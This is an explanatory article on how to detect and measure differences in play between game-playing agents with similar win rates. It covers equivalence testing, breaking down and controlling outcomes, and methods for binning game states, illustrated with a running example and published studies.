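# Comparing how game-playing agents behave when their win rates are similar

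## What a win rate leaves out

Game-playing agents are programs that choose moves in games such as chess, racing simulators or text adventures. People usually compare two agents by counting wins, but agents that win equally often can play quite differently. One may fight for the left side of a map while the other fights for the right, or both may reach the same positions and do different things there. Recorded games contain enough information to detect and measure such differences. The procedure starts with matching the agents' outcomes, recording their play and sorting game states into groups. The next steps are to compare which groups each agent visits, compare what the agents do in the groups they share, and interpret any disagreement between the two comparisons. The final steps are to check whether the result could be due to chance, explain the difference and test whether it matters.

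### The basic terms

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. A state is the situation of the game at one moment, including where the pieces stand, the score, and whose turn it is. An action is a choice available to the agent in that state. A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose actions. It can be deterministic, always giving the same action in the same state, or random, giving each action a probability, written π(a | s) for action a in state s. Some policies also depend on what happened earlier in the game. A trajectory is the recorded sequence of states and actions in one game.

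An outcome measure, such as the win rate or the average final score, is computed only from how games end. The return, the sum of the rewards an agent collects over a game, is also an outcome measure because it works like a final score. A process measure, such as the share of moves an agent makes on the left side of the map, is computed from what happens during play.

Lin (2025), in *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence*, a dissertation on how to define and measure styles of play, makes much the same distinction between differences in behaviour and differences in results, and adds that neither implies the other. Two agents can respond differently to the same positions and still get the same results. One policy can also get different results on two occasions because the starting positions, the partners or the dice were different. Lin gives the example of Go, where professionals with comparable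 Elo ratings (computed from wins and losses) have styles that other players recognise.

### Why many policies share one win rate

The chance that a policy π produces a particular trajectory τ is a product of many small chances:

P(τ) = p(s₀) × π(a₀ | s₀) × T(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) × T(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × …

Here p(s₀) is the probability of the starting position, and T is the probability that the game moves to a given next state, which covers both the dice and the opponent's reply. The win rate is the sum of P(τ) over all trajectories that end in a win. It leaves out everything else about the distribution of trajectories, which is a lot in long games. *CivBench* (2026) notes that one result in Civilization VI reflects hundreds of decisions. *Agent Behavior Maps* (Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) describes the success rate as "only one projection of behavior". How often an agent takes each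 action is another projection of the same distribution.

Agents can play differently and still have the same win rate. Suppose a game has two opening moves and each leads to a win 52 per cent of the time. An agent that always plays the first, an agent that always plays the second and an agent that tosses a coin will all win 52 per cent of their games. Win rates can also match when an agent does better with one opening than the other. An agent that wins 70 per cent of games after the first opening and 40 per cent after the second, and plays the first in 40 per cent of its games, also wins 52 per cent overall (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.52).

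Many different policies can have the same win rate. In a game with only four kinds of state and two actions in each, four probabilities describe a policy completely. Fixing the win rate at 52 per cent gives one equation in four unknowns, which usually has infinitely many solutions.

Training does little to narrow down how an agent plays. The book *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the field's central idea as specifying the agent's goal while leaving open how it should behave. In the standard setting, with finitely many states and actions, at least one best policy exists, and in each state it picks an action with the highest expected long-run reward. If two actions tie, choosing either one, or any mixture of them, is equally good. Chance can then determine which the trained agent learns. Lin points out that agents with the same algorithm and reward function can diverge because of random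 starting weights and noise in the sampled games.

Some games leave agents no room to win in different ways. If an opponent allows exactly one winning line, an agent that wins every game must be playing that line. Lin mentions dangerous moments in adventure games, where agents with different intentions all choose the one response that keeps them alive. How much a win rate narrows down an agent's behavior therefore depends on the game, and a middling rate generally narrows it down less than a perfect one.

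A win rate is still a partial guide to behaviour. Fujikawa and colleagues ran 100 language models in ALFWorld, a text-based environment of household tasks, and compared the models' action sequences by edit distance, which counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into another. For each model, the five others closest to it in success rate acted more like it than the rest did, by 0.65 standard deviations on average. The gap rose to 0.88 when the researchers instead chose the five models that gave the most similar pattern of probabilities to a fixed set of recorded actions, so success rate missed some of the similarity in how models acted. Each model played each task only once, and the researchers did not check how much a single model varies from run to run, so some of the measured distance between models may be noise.

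### Equifinality and identification

In the behavioural sciences, equifinality means that different paths can lead to the same end. *Position* (Cherep, Singh and Maes, 2026), a paper arguing for behavioural tests of AI agents, gives the example of two negotiators who obtain the same discount for a client. One listens for shared values and persuades, while the other makes threats. Anyone who sees only the discount cannot tell which negotiator did what.

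They then state the point formally. Let M be an evaluation metric, such as the win rate, which assigns a value M(π) to every policy π. Let φ be some property of policies that matters to the evaluator, such as robustness or the strategy an agent follows. If there are two policies with

M(π₁) = M(π₂) but φ(π₁) ≠ φ(π₂),

then M does not identify φ.

One such pair is enough to establish the claim, which is fairly modest. Two agents with equal win rates need not differ in φ, but their equal win rates cannot rule out a difference. Whether the win rate identifies a property also depends on the property. It does identify whether an agent wins more than half its games, and Cherep and colleagues do not want to replace competitive benchmarks where the metric identifies the property of interest.

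Their remedy is a second function B, computed from trajectories, that differs between two policies whenever φ does. B may also separate policies that agree on φ, and in practice it often does. *PopGen* (Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a cooperative cooking game, in which two chefs walk different routes through the kitchen while both follow the strategy of carrying only onions. The chefs differ on a measure of routes but not on a measure of who does which job, so someone who cares about the division of labour should use the second measure.

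Reporting more outcomes can still miss differences in behaviour. *Objective-Behavior Alignment* (Mone, Osika and colleagues, 2026) describes a grid game in which a submarine trades the value of a treasure against the time it takes to reach it, with treasures on both the left and the right of the map. Among the policies that no other policy beats on both counts, those with similar scores for treasure and time could head in opposite directions. Mone and colleagues designed the game to produce this, so it shows only that two outcome scores can miss a difference in behaviour, as one can. They also caution that such a difference may or may not matter in use. It would matter a great deal if, for example, the left half of the map were another country's waters.

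Process measures, like win rates, can miss differences between agents. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) found policies that visit the same states and select the same actions but differ internally, for instance in which input features influence their choices. No measure computed only from states and actions can detect these internal differences.

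How an agent wins matters mainly because its results hold for the conditions of the test, and the way it gets them is evidence about how it would perform in other conditions. Cherep and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Raffin and colleagues compared learned controllers for walking robots with a very simple rhythmic controller that ignores the sensors. The simple controller was competitive on the usual benchmarks. Under sensor noise, the learned controllers got much worse, while the simple one kept working.

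Cooperative games show this even more clearly. Teiletche and colleagues used a game in which two agents must meet at one of four equally good landmarks. A pair that always meets at the first landmark does as well as a pair that always meets at the second, but if the pairs swap partners, the agents go to different landmarks and fail to meet. In the experiments, agents that had practised only with partners produced by ordinary self-play (training with copies of oneself) scored zero with the least compatible of the unfamiliar partners. Agents that had practised with a deliberately varied set of partners averaged 1.41 on the same test.

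### The hill-climbing case of 2022

*Beyond Rewards* (Omidshafiei, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) is an early demonstration, with several agents at once, that similar returns can come from different behaviour. The researchers trained three agents in a very simple world, a flat area with three hills equally far from the centre, where the agents start. Each agent earns reward for climbing any of the hills, and an episode lasts 50 time steps. The researchers repeated the training 50 times from scratch, picked two runs that ended with similar returns, and plotted the paths the trained agents took. The two runs showed "entirely different behaviors", although one of the three agents behaved the same way in both.

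This is unsurprising because equidistant hills are equally good. The reward gives an agent no reason to prefer one, so the choice can differ between training runs. The returns were similar but not identical. One such pair is enough to show that return does not identify behaviour, but the researchers chose this pair to illustrate their point, so it doesn't show how common such pairs are.

In a second game from the same paper, different behaviors earn equal payoffs by design. Two agents move around a plane with two marked regions. At each time step, each agent earns 1 if both are in the first region or if they are in different regions, and nothing if both are in the second. The agents can split up in two ways, so three arrangements earn the best payoff. Agents learned each of the three in at least one of 50 training runs.

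Omidshafiei and colleagues found these groupings with a neural network that learned only from recorded trajectories, without rewards or access to the policies. Simple counting is enough for a first comparison of two agents and is easier to check.

### A running example

An invented game has a map with four areas: left, centre, right and base. At each decision, an agent either advances or holds. Agents A and B each play 1,000 games against the same opponent, and the log records 10 decisions per game, or 10,000 per agent. A wins 520 games and B wins 512.

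The four areas serve as bins, which are groups of game states counted as the same. Every position in which the agent is deciding about the left of the map goes into "left", whatever else is happening on the board. The log then gives two kinds of numbers for each agent.

| Bin | A: share of decisions | B: share of decisions | A: probability of advancing | B: probability of advancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
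| Left | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Centre | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Right | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Base | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The two columns of shares are the agents' visitation distributions, and each adds up to 1. In the first row, A made 4,000 of its 10,000 decisions on the left, a share of 0.4, and B made 1,000 there.

Each entry in the two columns on the right is the probability that an agent advances when it is in that bin. Each comes from a separate conditional action distribution, which gives how often the agent takes each action in that bin, so the columns do not add up to 1. The agent holds the rest of the time, so in the base A advances with probability 0.2 and holds with probability 0.8, and B does the reverse. Both agents visited all four bins, which makes them shared bins. We can use the recordings to compare the agents' choices only in shared bins.

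## Matching the outcomes and recording the play

Agent A won 520 of its 1,000 games and agent B won 512. Luck can still shift a win rate by a fair amount over a thousand games, so the first step is to work out how far apart the true win rates could be.

### Testing whether two win rates are similar

An ordinary significance test measures how surprising the results would be if the agents were equally strong. The results for A and B would not be surprising, because two equally strong agents would end up at least 0.8 points apart in about 72 per cent of such experiments. This does not show that A and B are equally strong, since the test will also miss a real difference when there are too few games to detect it. Treating a failure to find a difference as proof that there is none is among the most common misreadings of data in science, according to *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell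 and Eisner, 2026).

In *Legal Is Not Good* (2026), a benchmark built on a new strategy game, a small Llama language model won 4 per cent of 50 games against random play when the prompt listed the legal actions in their usual order, and 18 per cent when the order was shuffled. The benchmark classes these results as "not distinguishable", which is reasonable with so few games, but a 14-point gap is not evidence that the win rates are equal.

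An equivalence test treats the agents as different unless the data show otherwise. The researcher chooses a margin δ, the smallest difference that would matter, and then tests two hypotheses, that A is better by δ or more and that B is better by δ or more. If the data reject both, the agents are equivalent within δ. The simplest method is to check that a 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −δ and +δ. The interval is 90 per cent rather than the usual 95 because each of the two tests has a 5 per cent error rate.

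For the running example:

difference = 0.520 − 0.512 = 0.008

standard error = √(0.520 × 0.480 / 1000 + 0.512 × 0.488 / 1000) ≈ 0.022

90 per cent interval = 0.008 ± 1.645 × 0.022 ≈ −0.029 to +0.045

A's true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2.9 points below B's to 4.5 points above it. The agents are therefore equivalent within a 5-point margin. With a 3-point margin the result is undetermined, because the data show neither a difference nor equivalence. Lakens (2017) points out in *Equivalence Tests* that data can also show both, because with enough games a difference can be clearly real and clearly too small to matter.

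Evaluators have to choose the margin before they see the data, because any two agents count as equivalent if the margin is wide enough (for A and B, anything above 4.5 points). There is no universal rule for choosing it, but Tomek and colleagues suggest asking what difference would change a decision. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), a study of language models, uses a margin of 2 points for that reason. *When One Step Is Enough* (2026), which compares the success rates of control policies, uses 3.

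A tight margin is expensive. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, give a formula for the sample size needed when the true difference is zero. For wins and losses near 50 per cent, where the variance of one game is about 0.25, an 80 per cent chance of showing equivalence requires

n ≈ 2 × 0.25 × (1.645 + 1.282)² / δ² ≈ 4.28 / δ²

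games per agent.

| Margin | Games per agent |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,700 |
| 3 points | 4,800 |
| 2 points | 10,700 |
| 1 point | 42,800 |

If A's true win rate is 0.8 points higher than B's, passing with the 2-point margin takes about 21,500 games per agent, because the difference leaves only 1.2 points of the margin. With 1,000 games each, A and B could not have passed with a margin of 2 or even 3 points, because the interval would have extended about 3.7 points on each side even if they had won the same number of games.

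When the developers of Stockfish, a leading chess program, simplify its code, they check that the new version is at most slightly weaker than the old one, which can take hundreds of thousands of games. Chess Programming Wiki's *Sequential Probability Ratio Test* gives the bounds for this check as −1.75 and 0.25 Elo. NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20250724-0756* (2025) records a simplification from July 2025 that passed after 317,280 games, with 81,589 wins, 81,678 losses and 154,013 draws. The check only tests whether the simpler version is too weak, because it would not be a problem if that version were stronger.

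All this applies to comparing two finished agents. Comparing two training methods requires more training runs, because extra games with the same trained agents don't show how the next run would turn out. Knopov and Shvai compared two ways of training an image model with two runs each. They calculate that this design had about a 3 per cent chance of showing equivalence within their margin. They would have needed twelve runs per method for an 80 per cent chance, even if the methods were identical.

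### Breaking the outcomes down

A win rate is an average over games, and those games usually come with labels such as the map, the opponent and the seat (who moves first, or which side of the board an agent starts on). Splitting the results by these labels takes little effort and can reveal differences between two agents without examining their moves.

*GVGAI-LLM* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested language models and older game-playing programs on six arcade-style games, with 25 attempts per game. The language model Gemini-3-flash and a search program called olets had identical averages.

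| Game | olets: wins | Gemini-3-flash: wins |
|---|---|---|
| Aliens | 100% | 80% |
| Boulderdash | 56% | 0% |
| Escape | 68% | 96% |
| RealSokoban | 0% | 4% |
| Sokoban | 24% | 68% |
| Zelda | 76% | 76% |
| Average | 54% | 54% |

Twenty-five attempts is a small sample, but the gaps in Boulderdash and Sokoban are too wide to be due to chance. The average would badly mislead anyone choosing between these two agents for a particular game.

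How a game ends can be just as informative. In Gin Rummy, a player can end a hand by "knocking" with a few unmatched cards left over, or hold out for "gin", with none. Kelidari, Haghi and Salmani (2026), in *A Gold-Standard Study of What Makes a Lightweight Game-Playing Agent Strong*, trained agents with different rewards for the two endings. Against random play, an agent rewarded for knocking won 99.4 per cent of its games and knocked in 97 per cent. An agent rewarded for gin won 98.3 per cent and went gin in 22 per cent.

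Two agents with the same overall win rate may also differ in how much they gain from moving first, or one may win quickly while the other wins through long games.

Splitting the games makes each comparison less precise. If A and B's games fell into ten groups of 100 per agent, the standard error of the difference within each group would be about 7 percentage points, and at least one of the ten groups is likely to show a sizeable gap by luck. Choosing the splits in advance helps, as *Legal Is Not Good* did by listing the effect of seat order among its questions before the games began.

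### When results go round in a circle

Splitting by opponent matters most when strength is non-transitive, where one agent beats a second, the second beats a third, and the third beats the first. Rock-paper-scissors is the standard example. Suppose the pool has three opponents, each with one move that it always plays, and a tie counts as half a win.

| Agent | Against rock | Against paper | Against scissors | Average |
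|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always rock | 50% | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Always paper | 100% | 50% | 0% | 50% |

The agents' averages match, but their results differ against every opponent in the pool, and paper always beats rock. The equal averages also depend on which opponents are in the pool. If a second opponent that always plays scissors is added, rock's average rises to 62.5 per cent and paper's falls to 37.5, although neither agent has changed.

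Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, worked out when a single rating can represent results like these. Let p_ij be the probability that agent i beats agent j. Elo ratings can reproduce all the pairwise results only if, for every three agents i, j and k,

log(p_ij / p_ji) + log(p_jk / p_kj) + log(p_ki / p_ik) = 0.

If three agents form a cycle in which each beats the next in 70 per cent of games, the log-odds around the cycle sum to 3 × log(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 2.54. Elo gives all three the same rating, so it predicts an even contest between any two of them.

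This happens with serious agents too. Balduzzi and colleagues examined results among two versions of the Go program AlphaGo and another Go program, Zen. The first AlphaGo version beat the second in 70 per cent of games, and the second beat Zen in every game, but Zen beat the first in 60 per cent. Elo ratings predicted the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings.

Their remedy, Nash averaging, weights the agents in the pool using a second game, in which two players each pick an agent and score by how strongly their pick beats the other's. The weights are the mixture of picks that neither player can improve on. In rock-paper-scissors, each move gets a weight of one third, and two copies of scissors share that third, so adding a copy doesn't change the total weight on scissors. The resulting ranking is fairer, but it still gives each agent only one number. To match two agents before comparing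 their play, it is better to run the equivalence test against each opponent separately, although this takes more games.

### Holding the opponent fixed

Process measures need recordings made under the same conditions, and the opponent is the condition most likely to cause trouble. In the formula for the probability of a trajectory, T covered both the dice and the opponent's reply. Written out, it is

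T(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b σ(b | s, a) × G(s′ | s, a, b)

where σ is the opponent's policy, b is its reply and G stands for the rules and the dice. A different σ leads to different states even if the agent's own policy stays the same. Agent B makes 40 per cent of its decisions on the right of the map and A makes 10 per cent. If B had faced an opponent that always attacks on the right, those numbers might say more about the opponent than about B. In the example both agents faced the same one. "The same" has to mean a frozen policy, since an opponent that keeps learning between games is a different opponent by the end.

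Self-play recordings have this problem. If A plays copies of A and B plays copies of B, the agent and the opponent change together, so we can't tell which of them produced a difference in the states. The win rates don't help either, because in a symmetric game any agent scores about 50 per cent against itself. Games between A and B have a milder form of the problem, because A's opponent is B and B's opponent is A.

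The choice of opponent also affects how different the agents look. Nearly every agent that Kelidari and colleagues trained beat random play about 99 per cent of the time, so matching win rates there meant little. Against a strong rule-based expert that the agents had never trained against, the differences in style mostly vanished, and even an agent rewarded three times as much for gin as for knocking went gin in under 1 per cent of games. A comparison against only one of these opponents would have been misleading about how the agents differ, so it makes sense to record play against several.

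### Seats, seeds and sampling

Each agent should play every seat equally often. *Text Is the Bottleneck* (2026), a study of four-player Mahjong, dealt 25 sets of tiles and had each agent play every set from all four seats, for 100 games. To check its bookkeeping, the study also ran 32 games with four copies of one deterministic program. The copies must share the finishing places equally under this rotation, and the tracked copy finished first, second, third and fourth eight times each.

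Using the same random seeds (the numbers that fix the shuffles and dice) for both agents removes some of the luck from the comparison. If the results of A and B on the same seed have correlation ρ, the standard error of their difference is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.3, the standard error of 2.2 points in the running example would fall to about 1.9. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) finds that with no correlation, pairing gives the same precision as separate seeds.

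Shared seeds are easy to get wrong because once the agents choose different actions, one of them may use an extra random number, and then every later roll differs. *MARL-BattleGrounds* (2026), a team combat benchmark, avoids this by tying each random number to a particular game, moment and agent, regardless of what happened earlier. *LocusRL* (2026) keeps separate seeds for the game, the opponent and the agent's own choices. Its first evaluation accidentally reused random numbers from training, so the researchers ran a new one with fresh seeds.

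Sampling settings determine how an agent turns its probabilities into actions, so changing them effectively changes the policy. An agent that gives advancing a probability of 0.8 will advance 80 per cent of the time if it samples and every time if it takes the most likely action. For language models, the prompt also affects which actions are chosen. When *Legal Is Not Good* shuffled its list of legal actions, the share of a Qwen model's choices that ended its turn rose from 28.7 to 46.7 per cent. Someone comparing two models with differently ordered lists could easily mistake the effect of the ordering for a difference in style.

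Even with all of this fixed, a language model on a remote server may respond differently when a run is repeated. *ERRAND* (2026), a study of agent memory, notes that its seeds reproduce the environment but not the model's exact responses. The log therefore has to record what happened, because a rerun may not reproduce it.

### What to log

For every decision, the log needs the full state, the legal actions in the order the agent saw them, the action it chose and the game number. The seat, opponent, seed, sampling settings and final result can be stored once per game.

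The legal actions show whether an agent chose not to do something or could not do it. If A could not advance in half of its base positions, the rules would partly explain its low rate of advancing there. The log should also mark any action that the software chose instead of the agent, such as a random legal move after a language model gave an unreadable answer.

The game number identifies which decisions came from the same game. A's 10,000 decisions come from only 1,000 games, and decisions within a game are related, so the later analysis has to account for this when separating a real difference in play from chance.

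A full log also lets researchers ask questions they had not thought of when the games were played. Without running new games, Li and colleagues found from their step-by-step records that agents bumped into walls for an average of 137 steps in a row in games they lost, compared with 14 in games they won. It is better to store the whole state than a label such as "left" or "base", because a label cannot be split into finer ones later.

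## Sorting game states into bins

We cannot compare two agents by counting full states, because most full states occur only once. Suppose the map in the running example has 400 squares and each side has five pieces. If pieces can share a square, there are 400¹⁰, or about 10²⁶, possible arrangements, and agents A and B made only 20,000 decisions between them. Both logs would contain the opening position and perhaps a few positions after it. Almost every later position would appear once, in one agent's log, so we would have no record of what the other agent does there.

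How often states repeat depends on the game. Atari games involve little randomness, so identical screens turn up in different recordings. In *An Unsupervised Video Game Playstyle Metric via State Discretization*, Lin, Chiu and Wu (2021) found no shared screens in TORCS, a car-racing simulator, after adding noise to the steering and acceleration.

The usual remedy is discretisation, a rule φ that assigns each state s to a bin φ(s). The rest is counting. If A made N_A decisions in total, N_A(b) of them in bin b, and took action a in N_A(b, a) of those, then

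share of A's decisions in b = N_A(b) / N_A

probability that A takes a in b = N_A(b, a) / N_A(b)

For example, A advanced in 2,000 of its 4,000 decisions on the left of the map, which gives a probability of 0.5.

### Too coarse and too fine

Bins that are too coarse merge situations that call for different play. This could happen if we merged left and right into "flanks" and centre and base into "middle", or put the whole map into one bin.

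| Bin | A: share of decisions | B: share of decisions | A: probability of advancing | B: probability of advancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flanks | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Middle | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Whole map | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

With the original four bins, A and B differ in where they play and in what they do in the centre and the base, but they look identical with two bins or one. Real differences would rarely cancel out completely, but they can cancel in part.

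Coarse bins can also make two agents' actions appear to differ when their policies are the same. Suppose both agents, when on the left, advance with probability 0.9 if the way is clear and 0.1 if it is blocked. If one finds the way clear half the time and the other finds it clear 80 per cent of the time, a single bin for the left will show them advancing with probabilities of 0.50 and 0.74.

If bins are so fine that every position has its own, A's and B's visitation distributions barely overlap, but two samples of A's own play would barely overlap either. There are also hardly any shared bins in which to compare actions. Having many bins also raises measured distances by chance alone.

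### Hand-chosen features

The four areas in the running example are hand-chosen bins. Someone who knows the game picks a few features that matter and ignores the rest.

Go-Explore, an algorithm that explores a game by remembering situations and returning to them, uses bins to tell which situations are new. For the platform game Montezuma's Revenge, *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) built the bins from the level, the room, the agent's position and the keys it held. Including the keys makes sense because an agent at a locked door should act differently depending on whether it has a key. An earlier paper, *Go-Explore* (2019), used position squares of 16 by 16 pixels.

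The choice of bins had a large effect on scores in Montezuma's Revenge. Agents averaged 43,791 points when trained from explorations that used shrunken screen images as bins, and 1,731,645 when the explorations used the hand-chosen features. Some of the gain came from a better rule for choosing where to return, which the position bins made possible. *Cell-Free Latent Go-Explore* (2022) also reports that slight changes to the bins alter Go-Explore's results in this game by an order of magnitude. These results concern exploration, but the same worry about the choice of bins applies to comparing agents.

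The great advantage of hand-chosen bins is that anyone who knows the game can understand a result such as "A makes 40 per cent of its decisions on the left". Lin lists the drawbacks: the features take expert work to design, often miss subtle or unexpected differences, and transfer poorly to other games.

### Equal-width bins

When a state is a short list of numbers, such as speeds and angles, a simple way to bin it is to cut the range of each number into equal intervals. With k intervals for each of d numbers, there are kᵈ bins. Kanervisto, Kinnunen and Hautamäki (2020) tried ten intervals per number on five control tasks in *General Characterization of Agents by States they Visit*.

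| Task | Numbers in a state | Bins |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 3 | 1,000 |
| CartPole | 4 | 10,000 |
| Acrobot | 6 | 1 million |
| LunarLander | 8 | 100 million |
| BipedalWalker | 24 | 10²⁴ |

The method gave stable results on the smaller tasks. On BipedalWalker, a simulated two-legged robot, it ran out of memory on a machine with 64 gigabytes. Storing only the bins that agents visited would avoid this, but 10,000 decisions can fill at most 10,000 of the 10²⁴ bins, and two agents would rarely fill the same ones.

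Kanervisto and colleagues proposed a softer kind of bin. They pool the states of all the agents and fit a mixture of bell-shaped clusters to them, 64 in the main experiments. A state can belong partly to several clusters. Each agent then gets its own copy of the clusters, in which each centre moves towards the average of that agent's states:

new centre = α × agent's average + (1 − α) × shared centre, where α = n / (n + 16)

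Here n is the number of the agent's states in the cluster, counting partial membership. Sixteen states move the centre halfway and a single state moves it about 6 per cent of the way, so a cluster that the agent hardly visited has little effect on the comparison. The method works in 24 dimensions, but its output, a set of shifted centres, is harder to read than a table of counts. The best number of clusters varied between tasks, and for some it was between one and four.

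### Shrunken screen images

When the only record of a state is the screen, a simple way to make bins is to shrink the image, remove the colour and round each pixel's brightness to a few levels. Even an 8 by 8 image with 16 levels has 16⁶⁴, or about 10⁷⁷, possible bins. The TORCS states consisted of four consecutive screens, which raises the number to 16²⁵⁶. Even after the screens were shrunk, the recordings had no bins in common.

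In *Evaluating Agents without Rewards*, Matusch, Ba and Hafner (2020) compared artificial agents with human players using 8 by 8 images whose pixels took one of four values. They measured overlap as the number of bins that both an agent and the humans visited, divided by the number that either visited. The highest overlap was about 3.5 per cent in the Atari game Breakout and 0.004 per cent in Minecraft. The human recordings were much shorter than the agents', which limits the possible overlap, but the difference in length alone would not make the Minecraft figure nearly so low.

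Shrinking an image ignores what it shows, so similar game states can land in different bins. Turning the camera in Minecraft, for example, changes most of the image but little in the game. Matusch and colleagues suspect that this is why a random agent seemed to visit a wider spread of states than any trained agent. Two different situations can also shrink to the same image. *Time-Myopic Go-Explore* (2023) suggests that such collisions might explain why only 57 of 100 Go-Explore runs reached the second level of Montezuma's Revenge.

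Ecoffet and colleagues choose the image size and the number of brightness levels automatically, by maximising

score = H / √(|n/T − 1| + 1)

where n is the number of bins in use, T is a target number and H measures how evenly the states are spread over the bins, from 0 to 1. Pooling A's and B's decisions gives shares of 0.25, 0.30, 0.25 and 0.20 in the four areas, so H is about 0.99. With a target of four, the four areas score 0.99 and the flanks-and-middle version scores 0.82. With a target of two, the four areas score 0.70 and the flanks-and-middle version scores a perfect 1, although it hides every difference between the agents. The formula is a reasonable way to avoid extremes, but evenly filled bins can still be the wrong bins.

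### Learned codes

A neural network can learn the bins from recorded screens. The standard method is the vector-quantised autoencoder, which van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu (2017) introduced in *Neural Discrete Representation Learning*. It assigns an image to a code as follows:

1. A network called the encoder turns the image into a grid of vectors, each a short list of numbers.
2. The program compares each vector with a codebook, a learned list of K vectors, and finds the nearest entry.
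3. The numbers of the chosen entries, read across the grid, form the code. Images with the same code belong to the same bin.

For example, if the codebook contains (0, 0) and (1, 1) and the encoder produces (0.9, 0.7), the squared distances are 1.30 and 0.10, so that grid cell gets entry 2.

During training, a second network, the decoder, rebuilds the image from the chosen codebook entries. Training minimises the sum of three terms:

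reconstruction error + ‖sg[z] − e‖² + β‖z − sg[e]‖²

Here z is the encoder's vector, e is the nearest codebook entry, and sg means that training treats the quantity in brackets as fixed. The reconstruction error makes the code keep enough information to redraw the image. The middle term moves the codebook entry towards the encoder's vector, and the last term keeps the encoder's vector close to the entry, with its weight β usually set to 0.25. The choice of nearest entry changes abruptly, so it has no useful gradient (the signal used to adjust the network). Training therefore copies the gradient from the decoder's input straight to the encoder's output.

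The ordinary version allows far too many codes for comparing agents. Van den Oord and colleagues used a 32 by 32 grid with 512 codebook entries, which gives 512¹⁰²⁴ possible codes. Having this many helps in reconstructing images in detail, but two recordings would almost never share a code.

Lin, Chiu and Wu's hierarchical version adds another encoder on top of the grid. In its usual setting, this encoder outputs 500 numbers in 20 groups of 25, and the program matches each group to the nearer of two codebook entries. This gives 20 binary digits, so there are 2²⁰, or about a million, possible codes. Another decoder rebuilds the lower grid from this short code. Training mixes the rebuilt grid with the original in random proportions, which forces the short code to carry useful information.

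They also trained the network to predict the player's action, not only to redraw the screen, so that the codes retain what matters for decisions, such as an approaching bend. In a TORCS test in Lin's 2025 dissertation, removing action prediction reduced the average number of shared bins from about 187 to 1.4.

The encoder receives only the screen, so a code cannot simply record the action. The codes still depend on whose play the network learned from, so they may merge situations that those players treated alike but other agents would treat differently. For TORCS, the network learned from 14,502 decisions by human players, so the bins are at least not tailored to any of the agents in the comparison.

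Learned codes can put nearly identical screens in different bins. Lin tested versions with 2¹⁶ codes on ordinary photographs and found that adding noise with a standard deviation of 1, on a brightness scale that normally runs from 0 to 255, changed the code of 11 to 16 per cent of them. People would not notice such noise. Lin still considers the codes stable at this level.

### The identification task

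To judge a set of bins, we need a test with known answers. In the identification task, researchers record two separate samples of play from each agent, a reference sample and a fresh one. They then match each fresh sample T to the reference sample C_q at the smallest distance:

match(T) = the agent q for which d(T, C_q) is smallest

The accuracy is the share of fresh samples matched to the agent that produced them. With n agents, random guessing gives an accuracy of 1/n. In Lin, Chiu and Wu's tests, the distance d is the average difference in how two agents act across the bins they share.

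High accuracy means that the bins and the distance together capture something consistent within each agent that differs between agents. It does not show what the difference is or whether it is important. Low accuracy could result from a poor choice of either the bins or the distance.

For the 2021 TORCS test, Lin, Chiu and Wu made 25 driving styles by combining five target speeds, from 60 to 80, with five levels of noise in the controls. Each sample contained 1,024 decisions. Raw screens and shrunken images both scored 4 per cent, the same as guessing, while learned codes scored 69.73 per cent. The 4 per cent scores don't measure how alike the styles were, because there were no shared bins to compare.

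The learned codes had less of an advantage on Atari, where the researchers compared 20 agents per game, so guessing would score 5 per cent. They trained the agents with four algorithms, using five random starts for each.

| Game | Raw screens | Shrunken images | Learned codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 67.1% | 92.2% | 98.7% |
| Breakout | 59.1% | 59.9% | 93.8% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 71.0% | 96.8% | 93.9% |
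| Pong | 34.2% | 94.2% | 91.6% |
| Q*bert | 30.0% | 83.7% | 94.6% |
| Seaquest | 15.0% | 42.7% | 93.9% |
| Space Invaders | 30.4% | 56.1% | 79.7% |

Shrunken images did slightly better than learned codes in Ms. Pac-Man and Pong, and they require no training, so they are worth trying first in a game where screens repeat.

In some games, states don't need to be binned. Lin, Chiu and Wu (2024), in *Perceptual Similarity for Measuring Decision-Making Style and Policy Diversity in Games*, trained a program to play the number puzzle 2048 and saved ten versions during training. Using the exact 4 by 4 board as the state, they correctly identified which version had played a single game 98.9 per cent of the time. The game adds new tiles at random, but each version had 500 reference games, and evidently enough boards recurred for this to work.

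### What bin size does

The 2021 paper also varied the number of codes in TORCS. In these tests, the measure had to distinguish only five speeds or five noise levels, so random guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time.

| Possible codes | Five speeds | Five noise levels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.4% | 38.3% |
| 2⁴ | 70.9% | 52.8% |
| 2⁸ | 68.9% | 63.9% |
| 2¹⁶ | 89.7% | 78.3% |
| 2²⁰ | 91.2% | 81.3% |
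| 2³² | 84.5% | 74.5% |
| 2⁶⁴ | 66.4% | 55.7% |

Both columns peak at 2²⁰ codes, then fall as adding codes leaves fewer shared bins. A single bin compares only the agents' overall use of the controls. This identified the speed 79 per cent of the time but was much worse at identifying the noise level. For speed, 16 or 256 codes did worse than one, so adding bins does not always help, even when there are few of them.

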